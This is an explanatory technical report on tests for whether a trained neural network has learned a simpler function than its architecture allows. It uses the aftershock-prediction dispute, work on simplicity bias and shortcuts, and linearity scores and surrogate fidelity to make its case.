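# Detecting when a trained neural network has learned a much simpler function than its architecture allows

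## What does it mean for a network to learn a simpler function than it could?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training adjusts these constants in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. With enough constants, a network can represent almost any relation between inputs and outputs, but the function it learns can be much simpler, such as one close to a weighted sum of the inputs or a rule that uses only two or three of them. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit equally well. Another is that some problems need only a simple function. Researchers have several tests for whether a given network has learned a simpler function than it could, and these tests measure different things. A dispute among seismologists in 2018 and 2019 depended on those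 differences.

### The aftershock network

A large earthquake (the mainshock) changes the stress in the rock around it, and smaller earthquakes (aftershocks) follow. Seismologists have good empirical laws for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but predicting where they will occur is harder. For that, seismologists usually use the Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates whether the mainshock has pushed faults of an assumed orientation closer to slipping.

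In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried a neural network instead in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*. They took 199 models of fault slip, covering 118 mainshocks, and divided the rock around each rupture into five-kilometre cubes. They labelled a cube 1 if at least one aftershock occurred in it within about a year, and 0 otherwise. The change of stress at a point has six independent components. The network received the absolute values of those components and the negatives of those values, twelve inputs in all, and output the probability that the cube would contain aftershocks.

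The network had six hidden layers of 50 units each between its input and output. A layer is a row of units that all take in the numbers from the row before. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a separate constant, called a weight, adds the results and one more constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation function. The curve here was the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at −1 and 1. Without such curves, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The final unit's total is the logit, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%. The first hidden layer had 650 weights and biases, the next five had 12,750 together and the output had 51, for a total of 13,451 adjustable constants.

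The team scored the network by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without them. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On mainshocks held back from training, the network scored 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion scored 0.583. Neither predicted aftershocks reliably. Fewer than 2% of the training cubes contained aftershocks, and only 6% of the test cubes that the network gave a probability above one half contained them.

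To find out what the network had learned, DeVries and colleagues then compared its output with 40 simple measures of stress, each scaled, shifted and bent into an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The three that stood out were the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (an engineering formula for when a material yields) and the sum of the absolute values of the six components. Each of these accounted for over 98% of the variation in the output of the 13,451-parameter model (R-squared above 0.98). The paper's figure also shows that two of them scored about 0.847 when each was used alone to rank the test cubes.

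That figure got less attention than the 0.849. The following spring, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, fitted a logistic regression, which is a network with one unit and no hidden layers. Its logit was β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(x), where x is one of the three stress measures. With two adjustable constants, it reached an AUC of 0.85, and its precision at the 50% threshold was 5.4%, the same as when they re-ran the original network. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the cubes, and this regression ranks them exactly as x does, so its AUC is the same as that of x without any fitting. The two constants only convert stress into a probability. Mignan and Broccardo also pointed out that members of the same Harvard and Google group had obtained about 0.85 from single stress measures in 2017, a year before the network appeared.

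They then dropped stress altogether. A regression on the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d of the mainshock, both in metres, scored 0.86 with the logit 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(r) + 1.16 log₁₀(d). A person can read from this formula that the odds of an aftershock are roughly inversely proportional to distance and roughly proportional to the square root of the slip. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, adds a reason why such a simple model was enough. The network's input was a table rather than a map, with twelve input columns, one row per cube and no information about neighbouring cubes. By comparison, networks that read handwritten digits take in 784 pixels and can do so with two hidden layers.

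*Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Brendan Meade, the senior author of the original paper, published a *Reply to* the comment in the same issue (2019). According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, Meade wrote that close approximation by a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". Meade is right, since the 98% figure is in the abstract. But Mignan and Broccardo are also right that the extra 13,449 constants added almost no accuracy. When DeVries and colleagues left out the deepest cubes, the network scored 0.833 and the two single measures scored 0.838. When they retrained the network on twenty other versions of the data, it scored higher in eighteen, with scores the paper calls comparable.

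Shah (2019), in *Stand Up for Best Practices*, made a separate complaint about how the team had split the data. Shah alleged leakage, which means that training gives a model information it should not have when it is tested. Leakage is not rare. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count 294 affected papers in 17 fields. DeVries and colleagues had assigned whole mainshocks at random, about 75% to training and the rest to testing. In an interview for Practical AI's *When data leakage turns into a flood of trouble*, Shah objected that some of the earthquakes happened near one another in time and place, and that related ones should have stayed on the same side of the split. Shah also noticed that the network scored much higher on the test data than on the training data. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, and DeVries and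 colleagues rejected the criticism.

The network scored higher on the test earthquakes than on the data it trained on. Mignan told Synced that it was "significantly overfitting", but an overfitted model does better on its training data. An easier set of test earthquakes would explain the gap at least as well. If there was any leakage, it would cast doubt on the test score of 0.849, but not on the finding that the network's output follows a single stress number, because that comparison involves no aftershocks.

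### Capacity and the learned function

Nobody in the dispute denied that six layers of 50 units can represent very complicated functions of stress. That is a fact about the architecture, the arrangement of layers and units before training has set any weights. The *learned function* is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs that a particular trained network computes.

*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between *expressive capacity* and *effective complexity*. It gives the example of the formula ax² + bx + c, which can express any quadratic but becomes the straight line x + 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. Expressive capacity is the upper limit on complexity across the family of functions a model can express, while effective complexity is the complexity of one function in that family, with its constants fixed. Which function training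 produces depends on the optimisation procedure and the data. The same architecture will typically compute a much simpler function after training on two classes that a straight line can separate than after training on a million photographs.

A parameter count is therefore poor evidence about the learned function. In the aftershock network, for example, the first six inputs are stress components and the last six are always their negatives, so in each first-layer unit the weights on a component and its negative affect the output only through their difference. One could delete 300 of the network's 13,451 parameters and adjust 300 others so that the output stays exactly the same for every possible set of stress components.

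You can't always tell from a network's weights that it has learned a simple function. The quadratic ax² + bx + c is a straight line when a = 0, but a deep network can compute a nearly straight line with no zero weights, either because curves cancel or because units stay in the flat or straight stretches of their activation functions. Most tests therefore compare the learned function's outputs with those of something simpler.

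### Kinds of simplicity

"Simple" has at least six meanings in this literature, and a network can be simple in one of them and complicated in the others.

A function is *linear* if it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. (Mathematicians call this affine and keep "linear" for the case without the constant.) It is *additive* if it is a sum of separate curves, one for each input variable, so the effect of changing one input never depends on the others. It has *low-dimensional dependence* if the output changes only along a few directions of the input space, where a direction may be a single input or a fixed weighted combination of many. It follows *a few rules* if one can write it as a short decision tree of yes-or-no questions.

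Functions of two inputs are enough to show that these come apart:

| Function | Linear? | Additive? | Directions it depends on | Short decision tree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | yes | yes | 1 | no |
| sin(x₁) | no | yes | 1 | no |
| x₁² + x₂² | no | yes | 2 | no |
| x₁x₂ | no | no | 2 | no |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | no | no | 1 | no |
| 1 if x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, otherwise 0 | no | no | 2 | yes |

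The product x₁x₂ uses only two inputs, which would count as very simple in a problem with a thousand inputs, but it can't be written as a sum of functions that each take one input. For any such additive function f, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) equals 0, whereas for the product it equals 1. The sine of a single input, by contrast, is trivially additive but far from a straight line over a full wave.

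The other two kinds concern the network's internal structure. A matrix of weights has *low rank* if it passes on only a few independent combinations of the numbers it receives. In the first layer, this limits the learned function. If the first matrix passes on a single combination, the output can depend on the inputs only through that combination. In later layers, low rank is much weaker evidence of a simple function, because even a single number passed on may already be an intricate function of the inputs. A network makes *little use of depth* if removing most of its layers, or replacing them with linear maps, would change the output little. The function it computes can still be nonlinear, because a single very wide layer can represent complicated functions.

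The aftershock network fits the third description best. One of the three measures that matched it, the sum of absolute values, is an equally weighted sum of the network's own inputs, so the claim is that the output varies along one direction out of the six available. Whether the function is also linear depends on the output scale, which a claim of linearity has to specify. In the comparison by DeVries and colleagues, the logit is a straight line in that sum and the probability is an S-shaped curve. In Mignan and Broccardo's regression, even the logit is curved, because they took a logarithm first.

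A claim that a network has learned a simpler function should also name the inputs that function may use. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) found that a network's advantage over a linear model of weekly earthquake counts disappeared once the linear model had a separate constant for each map cell, because the network had been using the cell's identity.

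### The reference distribution and the tolerance

Trained networks are hardly ever exactly linear or additive. People find networks that are approximately so, and then need to specify on which inputs the approximation holds and how close it is.

The *reference distribution* is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which one tests a claim of simplicity. The choice of distribution can by itself determine whether the claim holds, even though the function stays the same. In the earlier example x₁x₂, suppose the two inputs vary independently with the same mean m and variance s². If we write each input as m plus a deviation, u₁ or u₂, the product is m² + m(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂. Everything except the last term is linear, and the best linear approximation has an R-squared of 2m²/(2m² + s²). If both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this is zero, so a linear model explains none of the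 variance. Between 0 and 1 it is 0.86. Between 9 and 11 it is 0.998, and an analyst with data only from that range would correctly report that the function is nearly linear there.

In the aftershock case, the figure of over 98% comes from two idealised faults, one slipping sideways and one slipping vertically, with the forecast averaged along the length of the fault. It was not measured on the real test earthquakes, whose ruptures are irregular. The match may well hold there too, and the nearly equal AUC scores suggest that it mostly does. Because the last six inputs always mirror the first six, infinitely many weighted sums of the twelve agree on every real cube but disagree on inputs that break this pattern. Testing on real cubes therefore cannot show which of those sums the network would follow on such inputs, and the same limit applies to any data with this kind of redundancy.

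The *tolerance* is the amount of disagreement that one is prepared to ignore. An R-squared of 0.98 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 14% (the square root of 0.02) of the standard deviation of the network's output. That error is small for a map of where aftershocks cluster, but if somebody acts on whether the output crosses a threshold, it may be large for cases near the threshold. R-squared also averages over inputs, so a surrogate can score 0.98 while failing completely on a rare kind of input.

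At that tolerance, three different formulas passed as descriptions of one network, but at least two of them cannot be exactly right. The network receives only the absolute values of the stress changes and their negatives. It therefore gets identical inputs, and must give identical outputs, for a change of 1 along each of two axes and a change of 1 along one and −1 along the other, with everything else zero. But the von Mises measure is 1 in the first case and about 1.73 in the second, and the maximum shear stress doubles, because both formulas use signs that the network never received. They still track its output because all these quantities are large near the fault and fade with distance. A close match is therefore much better evidence that the learned function is nearly one-dimensional on these inputs than that the network "identified" a particular physical quantity.

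### Fidelity and accuracy

A *surrogate* is a simple model trained to reproduce a network's outputs instead of the true labels. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's. *Accuracy* is how closely a model's outputs match the true labels. People confuse the two partly because the same statistic can measure either. For example, R-squared measures fidelity when it is computed against the network's forecasts and accuracy when it is computed against actual outcomes.

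By these definitions, DeVries and colleagues built surrogates and measured their fidelity on synthetic faults. Mignan and Broccardo instead fitted their regressions to the real aftershock labels and compared accuracy. One of the regressions used distance and slip, which the network never received. Their result shows whether the network is needed for this forecast, but it does not by itself establish what the network computes.

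Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Suppose a network and a simple rule each classify 85% of cases correctly. If there are only two classes and both make errors on the same cases, they agree on every input. If they make errors on entirely different cases, they disagree on 30% of inputs, and a description of the rule would describe the network poorly. High agreement, however, does guarantee similar accuracy. If two classifiers disagree on only 2% of inputs, their accuracies on the same distribution differ by at most two percentage points.

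High fidelity is not evidence that either model is good, since a surrogate can perfectly match a network that has learned nonsense. Equal AUCs also don't show that two models give the same probabilities, because AUC depends only on rankings. Two models can rank every cube identically, and so have the same AUC, while one gives a cube a probability of 10% and the other gives it 60%.

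## Why does training tend to produce simple functions, and when does it stop?

A network usually starts with random weights, which training changes by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Although nothing in this procedure explicitly favors simplicity, the function a network computes is typically close to a simple one early in training and becomes more complicated later. Sometimes it stays close to the simple one throughout training.

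### The linear start

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier could explain at each stage of training. They used a metric from information theory instead of comparing accuracies, because equally accurate classifiers can make different predictions.

Let Y be the true label of an input, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction, each of them 0 or 1. If both labels are equally common, someone who knows nothing else about the input has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing F reduces that uncertainty. A classifier that is right 80% of the time on both classes supplies about 0.28 bits, and one that is right 58% of the time supplies only about 0.02. The conditional mutual information I(F;Y|L)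 is the further reduction that F brings to someone who already knows L. The performance that one can attribute to the linear classifier is the difference:

I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

If the network's prediction adds no information to the linear classifier's, the second term is zero and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's performance. Dividing the difference by I(F;Y) gives the share of performance that the linear classifier accounts for, where 1 means all of it.

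This share is different from fidelity. Suppose a network matched the linear classifier on 90% of inputs and gave the opposite answer on a random 10%. Its disagreements with the classifier would carry no information about the label, so the share would be 1 even though fidelity would be only 90%.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four yes-or-no tasks. The first was to tell whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset was 0–4 or 5–9. The second and third used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one, the network had to tell animals from objects, and in the other, the first five classes from the last five. The fourth used artificial data, with a label that depended on a weighted sum of 100 inputs plus the sine of another weighted sum. The table gives the shares at the training step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. The last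 column is for a "null model", an imaginary classifier that carries as much information about the label as the linear one but makes its errors at random.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share, linear classifier | Share, null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
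| Sine task | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The null model is needed because any two accurate classifiers overlap somewhat just by both being right. The main text of the paper assigns the pair 0.80 and 0.31 to the first-or-last-five task, while its appendix assigns it to animals and objects, as this report does. The appendix must be correct, because two classifiers that are each right 58% of the time and err independently would have a share of about 0.03, so 0.31 is far too high for the first-or-last-five task.

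The linear classifier beats the null model by a wide margin on every task, so early learning favours linear functions specifically, rather than any function that works moderately well. The paper's summary is that linear learning explains almost all of the early improvement. This slightly overstates the result for the end of the phase, when linear learning leaves a fifth to a quarter of the performance unexplained. On the first-or-last-five task, many linear classifiers do about equally well, and the team chose the one that best reproduced the network's outputs, which favours a high estimate of the share explained by linear learning.

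After this point the network keeps improving, while the part of its performance attributed to the linear classifier levels off without shrinking. A network can therefore go through an early linear phase and still end up with a nonlinear function. On the first-or-last-five task, an 18-layer network ended above 90% accuracy, which corresponds to at least 0.53 bits if its errors are balanced between the classes. The linear classifier's 0.02 bits can account for less than 4% of that. The team also compared this network with smaller convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) of two, four and six layers, and found a similar sequence. Each smaller network accounted for most of the performance up to a point, and then its contribution levelled off. The phases were less distinct than in the linear case.

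Even in the early phase, the network matches the simple function only on the reference distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points that lay almost along a single line. The labels came from a linear rule, but 10% of them were wrong. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, but away from the training points, the network's boundary between the two classes was strongly curved.

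### When the simplest feature is enough

A network that moves from simple to complex functions may stop before it reaches the one its designers wanted. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone is right for everything except polar bears, while shape is right almost always but takes a more complicated function. (This is a different Shah from the critic of the aftershock paper.)

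To test what networks do with such a choice, they joined pairs of images. Every image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and every image in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer predicted the label. Replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the networks' raw scores. The results were similar for four standard image architectures.

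Shah and colleagues used synthetic data, which let them define a feature's simplicity precisely as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. A "slab" feature, where the two classes alternate in bands along one input, needs one fewer than the number of bands. When the data had one linear feature and 249 slab features, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the linear one. Shah and colleagues proved that this happens for a one-hidden-layer network on a simplified version of the data.

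The networks also relied on the linear feature when it was right only 95% of the time and every seven-band slab was right 100% of the time. A perfect linear feature would have brought the error and the weight updates close to zero, leaving nothing to gain from the slabs, but this one was wrong on 5% of examples. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, and scrambling the linear feature reduced that to chance. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had also fitted most of the exceptions, presumably by memorising them one at a time. When the data lacked the linear feature, the same networks learned the slabs and scored 100%. Averaging several networks did not make them use the slabs when the linear feature was present, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

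These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere. Still, the results show that a simple learned function is weak evidence that the problem is simple. The training data may just have contained an easy cue, or *shortcut*, that will fail once the network is in use.

### More data

Whether a network stays with a shortcut depends partly on how many examples it sees. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Imagine sending somebody the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible, when they already have the inputs. You can first send a model that predicts the labels, and then whatever corrections the model's predictions require. The total cost is

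L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because p is imperfect. (A further cost, for randomness in the labels that no model could predict, is the same for every p.) The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. A complex model therefore becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If it takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit on each label, it pays for itself after 20,000 examples.

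Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two added cues. One was a colour that was easy to learn but less reliable, and the other was a set of small watermarks that were highly predictive but had to be memorised. They estimated how hard each feature was to learn by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and adding up the excess error. Then they trained networks on the full mixture and recorded how much data it took for the networks to switch from one feature to another, judging by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

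That is a strong result for such a simple theory, but it doesn't explain why neural networks learn some features more easily than others. The experiment measures a feature's difficulty by how slowly a network learns it from examples. It shows that learning speeds measured on separate features predict which one the network will use when more than one is available. The theory also assumes that the learner uses one feature at a time, whereas the real networks shifted gradually between features.

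As a result, more data can make a network less reliable. When the training set grew from small to medium, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the shape of the digit, which would work anywhere. With more data still, they switched to the watermarks, which work only in the settings where the training data came from. An audit of a network trained on a small sample may therefore be a poor guide to the same architecture trained on a large one.

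### The optimizer and the architecture

An optimizer, such as SGD, is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies a newer optimizer, Muon, which has become popular because it is fast. DeepSeek used it to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. SGD's update to each weight matrix is a sum of independent patterns of different sizes. Muon rescales these patterns to about the same size.

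The effect is easiest to see in a two-layer network without activation functions. Ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one after another, strongest first, and the time it takes to start on a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same rate, so the network never passes through a stage where it computes only the simplest part of the answer.

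The choice of optimizer can affect what the network finally learns. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards, but never 2 backwards. The network trained with SGD handled the missing step nearly as well as the forward step of 2, which suggests that it had learned the rule common to all the steps. The network trained with Muon did poorly on the missing step because it had learned the steps more separately.

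In another experiment, they added a single bright pixel to each image of a digit, and the pixel's position revealed which digit it was. The pixel is the simpler feature by Shah and colleagues' definition, because a linear classifier can use it to predict the digit perfectly. But SGD mostly learned the digit's shape first, and relied on it for longer than Muon did. SGD became worse than Muon at avoiding the shortcut only when they made the pixel much brighter. So what SGD learns first depends on the strength of a signal in the input as well as the simplicity of the function it requires, and Muon can be better or worse than SGD at avoiding a shortcut. All of these experiments are small, and nobody has shown how much the difference between the two optimizers matters in a large language model.

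Architecture also affects whether training produces a simple function. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers like the aftershock network, on a problem called parity. The input is a string of bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among a hidden half of them is odd. Parity is hard because knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the label, so there is no partial answer to start from.

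The MLP improved steadily with more data. It reliably learned parity on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit strings from 80,000. The transformer, given 10,000 training steps, did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. On 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, it scored 50.6% on its training data, which is hardly better than guessing. With ten times as many steps, it learned the same task perfectly. When some labels were wrong, the transformer was affected less than the MLP by the errors but more by the length of the string.

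The description-length account, in which more data always favours the better and more complex model, concerns which function is worth learning from N examples. It assumes that training can find that function, but Paren's transformer ran out of training steps before it did, so the pattern doesn't contradict the account. Paren attributes the pattern to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the comparison alone can't establish this, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularisation and learning-rate settings.

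### Training dynamics or the supply of simple functions

Simplicity bias has two main explanations. One is that SGD learns simple functions first, as it did in experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. The other is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the data would tend to find a simple one.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed the second explanation in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Many different weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. With five yes-or-no inputs there are about 4.3 billion possible yes-or-no functions, nearly all of which have no pattern. Choosing a network's weights at random produces simple functions far more often than choosing a function at random from that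 list would. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the evidence supports the view that the probability of getting a function from random weights falls exponentially as the function's description gets longer.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this to accurately predict which functions SGD-trained networks would learn on small yes-or-no problems. They took each function's probability under random weights and adjusted it for how well functions of that kind fit the data. They also found that the preference for simple functions exactly offsets the exponentially larger number of complex ones. This implies that simple and complex functions, each taken as a group, start out about equally likely, and the data can then determine which kind the network learns.

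Whether random weights tend to produce simple functions depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured how rapidly the output varied across the inputs. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, computed smooth, simple functions whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Networks with the hyperbolic tangent, which the aftershock network used, computed much more complex functions as their depth and weights grew. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simplicity, but it was useless in practice because it did not generalise. They point to an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who used no SGD but drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and found that such networks also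 do well on new data.

So simplicity bias can exist without SGD, but SGD may still contribute to it, and Teney and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The clearest evidence that the optimizer matters comes from the experiments with Muon, where changing the optimizer changed what the network learned, even though the architecture, and with it the supply of simple functions, stayed the same. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) also proves that, in certain two-layer networks, SGD with random noise added to the labels drives all the units to give the same response as one another to each training example. The proof requires unusual activation functions and at least as many input variables as training examples.

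In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find new activation functions and tested them on glued images like those of Shah and colleagues, with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the handwritten digit and did no better than chance from the photograph. With an activation function selected for the purpose, the network made real use of the photograph at first, but drifted back to the digit as training continued. The architecture had changed which feature the network initially preferred, but the dynamics of training still strongly influenced which one it ended up using.

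The same search shows that a simple function is not always the best one. For classifying images, the new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled GeLU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. The gains were larger for data in tables. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap by letting the output change abruptly when a single input crossed a threshold. The best level of complexity differed from one table to the next. Teney and colleagues list predicting before training whether an architecture will suit a data set as an open problem, so for now we have to test a network after training to find out how simple a function it has learned.

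## How can one test whether a whole model is close to linear?

The most direct test is to fit a linear surrogate to the network and see how much of the output it misses. It takes four steps:

1. Draw inputs from the reference distribution.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs. The true labels aren't needed.
3. Fit a linear regression, with a constant term, to those outputs.
4. Compute R-squared between the regression's predictions and the network's outputs on fresh inputs that played no part in the fit.

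The last step needs fresh inputs because a linear model with as many constants as data points can match any outputs. *Quantifying structural nonlinearity in a disordered Fabry-Pérot cavity* (2026), a study of light in an optical cavity, warns that R-squared is then 1 whatever the true relationship. Adding more points reduces this problem only gradually. If a network's outputs had no linear relation to its 1,000 inputs, a regression on 2,000 points would still have an R-squared of about 0.5 on those points and about −1 on fresh ones. Scoring the surrogate on its own training points therefore makes the network look too linear, while fitting it to too few points and scoring it on fresh ones makes the network look less linear than it is. The network can produce an output for any input, so the usual remedy is to run it on more inputs.

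### The linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls this R-squared the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the network, g is the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error, and E is the average over the reference distribution. A score of 1 means the network is exactly linear on that distribution, and 0 means the best linear model fits the network no better than a constant does. The score uses no labels, unlike the conditional-information measure of Nakkiran and colleagues.

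Eshbaugh trained small networks on four datasets. The first was artificial, with a target of x·sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network fitted the target with an R-squared of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01 (the score can fall slightly below zero on fresh inputs). The other three datasets were real data on medical insurance costs, concrete strength and California house prices. The linearity score was 0.92 for insurance and about 0.64 for concrete.

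On the insurance data, the linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output but none of the network's advantage over an ordinary linear regression. The paper reports an R-squared on the true costs of 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear regression fitted to the data, and only 0.67 for the surrogate. Eshbaugh suggests that the part of a network's function that a linear model misses may carry a disproportionate share of the predictive signal. Simple algebra explains why the surrogate loses the network's advantage, but not why it would score below the regression.

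Suppose the network has learned the conditional mean of y, which means that for each input it outputs the average of the true values that go with that input. Then y = f(x) + e, where the noise e averages to zero at every x. For any linear model g,

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − f)²] + E[(f − g)²]

The cross term vanishes because e averages to zero at every x. The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, so the linear model closest to the network is also the linear model closest to the data. With enough data, the surrogate and the ordinary regression should therefore be the same model and get the same score.

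The first term equals Var(y) − Var(f), and the second equals (1 − λ) Var(f), so together they come to Var(y) − λVar(f). Dividing by Var(y) and subtracting from 1 gives λVar(f)/Var(y). Since Var(f)/Var(y) is the network's own R-squared,

R²(g, y) = λ(f) × R²(f, y)

Eshbaugh's paper does not give this relation, but most of its results fit it well. For insurance, the product is 0.919 × 0.867, or about 0.797, and the observed score to compare it with is that of the ordinary regression.

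| Dataset | Linearity score × network's R² | Observed R² of a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance | 0.797 | 0.784 |
| Concrete strength | 0.572 | 0.594 |
| California housing | 0.551 | 0.576 |

These predictions are all within 0.03, although real networks only approximate the conditional mean and the test sets are finite. The 0.67 reported for the insurance surrogate does not fit. If it were right, adding the linear pattern that the network failed to learn to its output would raise its R-squared from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training is very unlikely to leave such a large linear pattern unlearned, so the figure may be a mistake.

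A network can therefore have a high linearity score even when replacing it with a linear model would lose substantial accuracy. On the insurance data, the network leaves 13% of the variance unexplained and the ordinary regression leaves 22%, so the regression's squared error is about 60% larger. For a given linearity score, this relative increase in error is larger when the network is more accurate. If a network has an R-squared of 0.99 and a linearity score of 0.95, the best linear model has about six times its squared error. If the network's R-squared is only 0.30, the same linearity score means the linear model's squared error is just 2% larger. The relation also implies that such a network's advantage over the best linear model always comes entirely from its nonlinear part, so finding this on the insurance and concrete data isn't evidence of anything specific to those datasets.

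The relation fails where the network is far from the conditional mean. Eshbaugh trained another network on California areas in the middle 80% by income and tested it on the richest and poorest tenths as well. In the middle group, the network's typical error was 0.52 (in units of $100,000) and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the richest tenth, the network's error was 0.93 and the surrogate's was 0.84. A surrogate can't beat a network that has learned the conditional mean, so the network must have extrapolated badly to rich areas. One could not have detected this from the linearity score, which was about 0.65 in both groups.

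In the poorest tenth, the score fell to 0.29. This may be because the network's outputs vary less among poor areas, which makes the same disagreement with the surrogate a larger fraction of their variance. Eshbaugh instead takes the low score as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. That seems less likely, because replacing the network with the surrogate raised the mean squared error by 0.16 in this group, compared with 0.25 in the middle group, so the two models probably disagreed less in poor areas.

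### Blending inputs

It is also possible to test for linearity without fitting anything. If f is linear, then for any two inputs x and z and any weight a,

f(ax + (1 − a)z) = a f(x) + (1 − a) f(z)

In words, the output for a blend of two inputs is the same blend of their outputs. Only linear functions satisfy this for every x, z and a. Seldon's Alibi software library includes a tool called *LinearityMeasure*, which samples several inputs near a given input x and averages the size of the gap between the two sides of the equation. A second version blends all the sampled inputs at once instead of in pairs.

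The default settings suit a check around one input better than a test of the whole model. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.model_linearity*, they blend each pair equally and sample points that differ from x by at most 4% of each input's range. At that distance, most functions look linear. For f(x) = x², the gap at the midpoint is (x − z)²/4, which is 0.25 for points 1 apart but 0.0004 for points 0.04 apart. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, so its local gap is often zero even if the whole function bends sharply. A test of the whole model should blend pairs drawn from across the reference distribution.

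The code also reports the raw gap, so a network that predicts prices in cents scores 100 times as high as the same network predicting them in dollars. Dividing the gap by the typical difference between the network's outputs on two random inputs removes the dependence on units.

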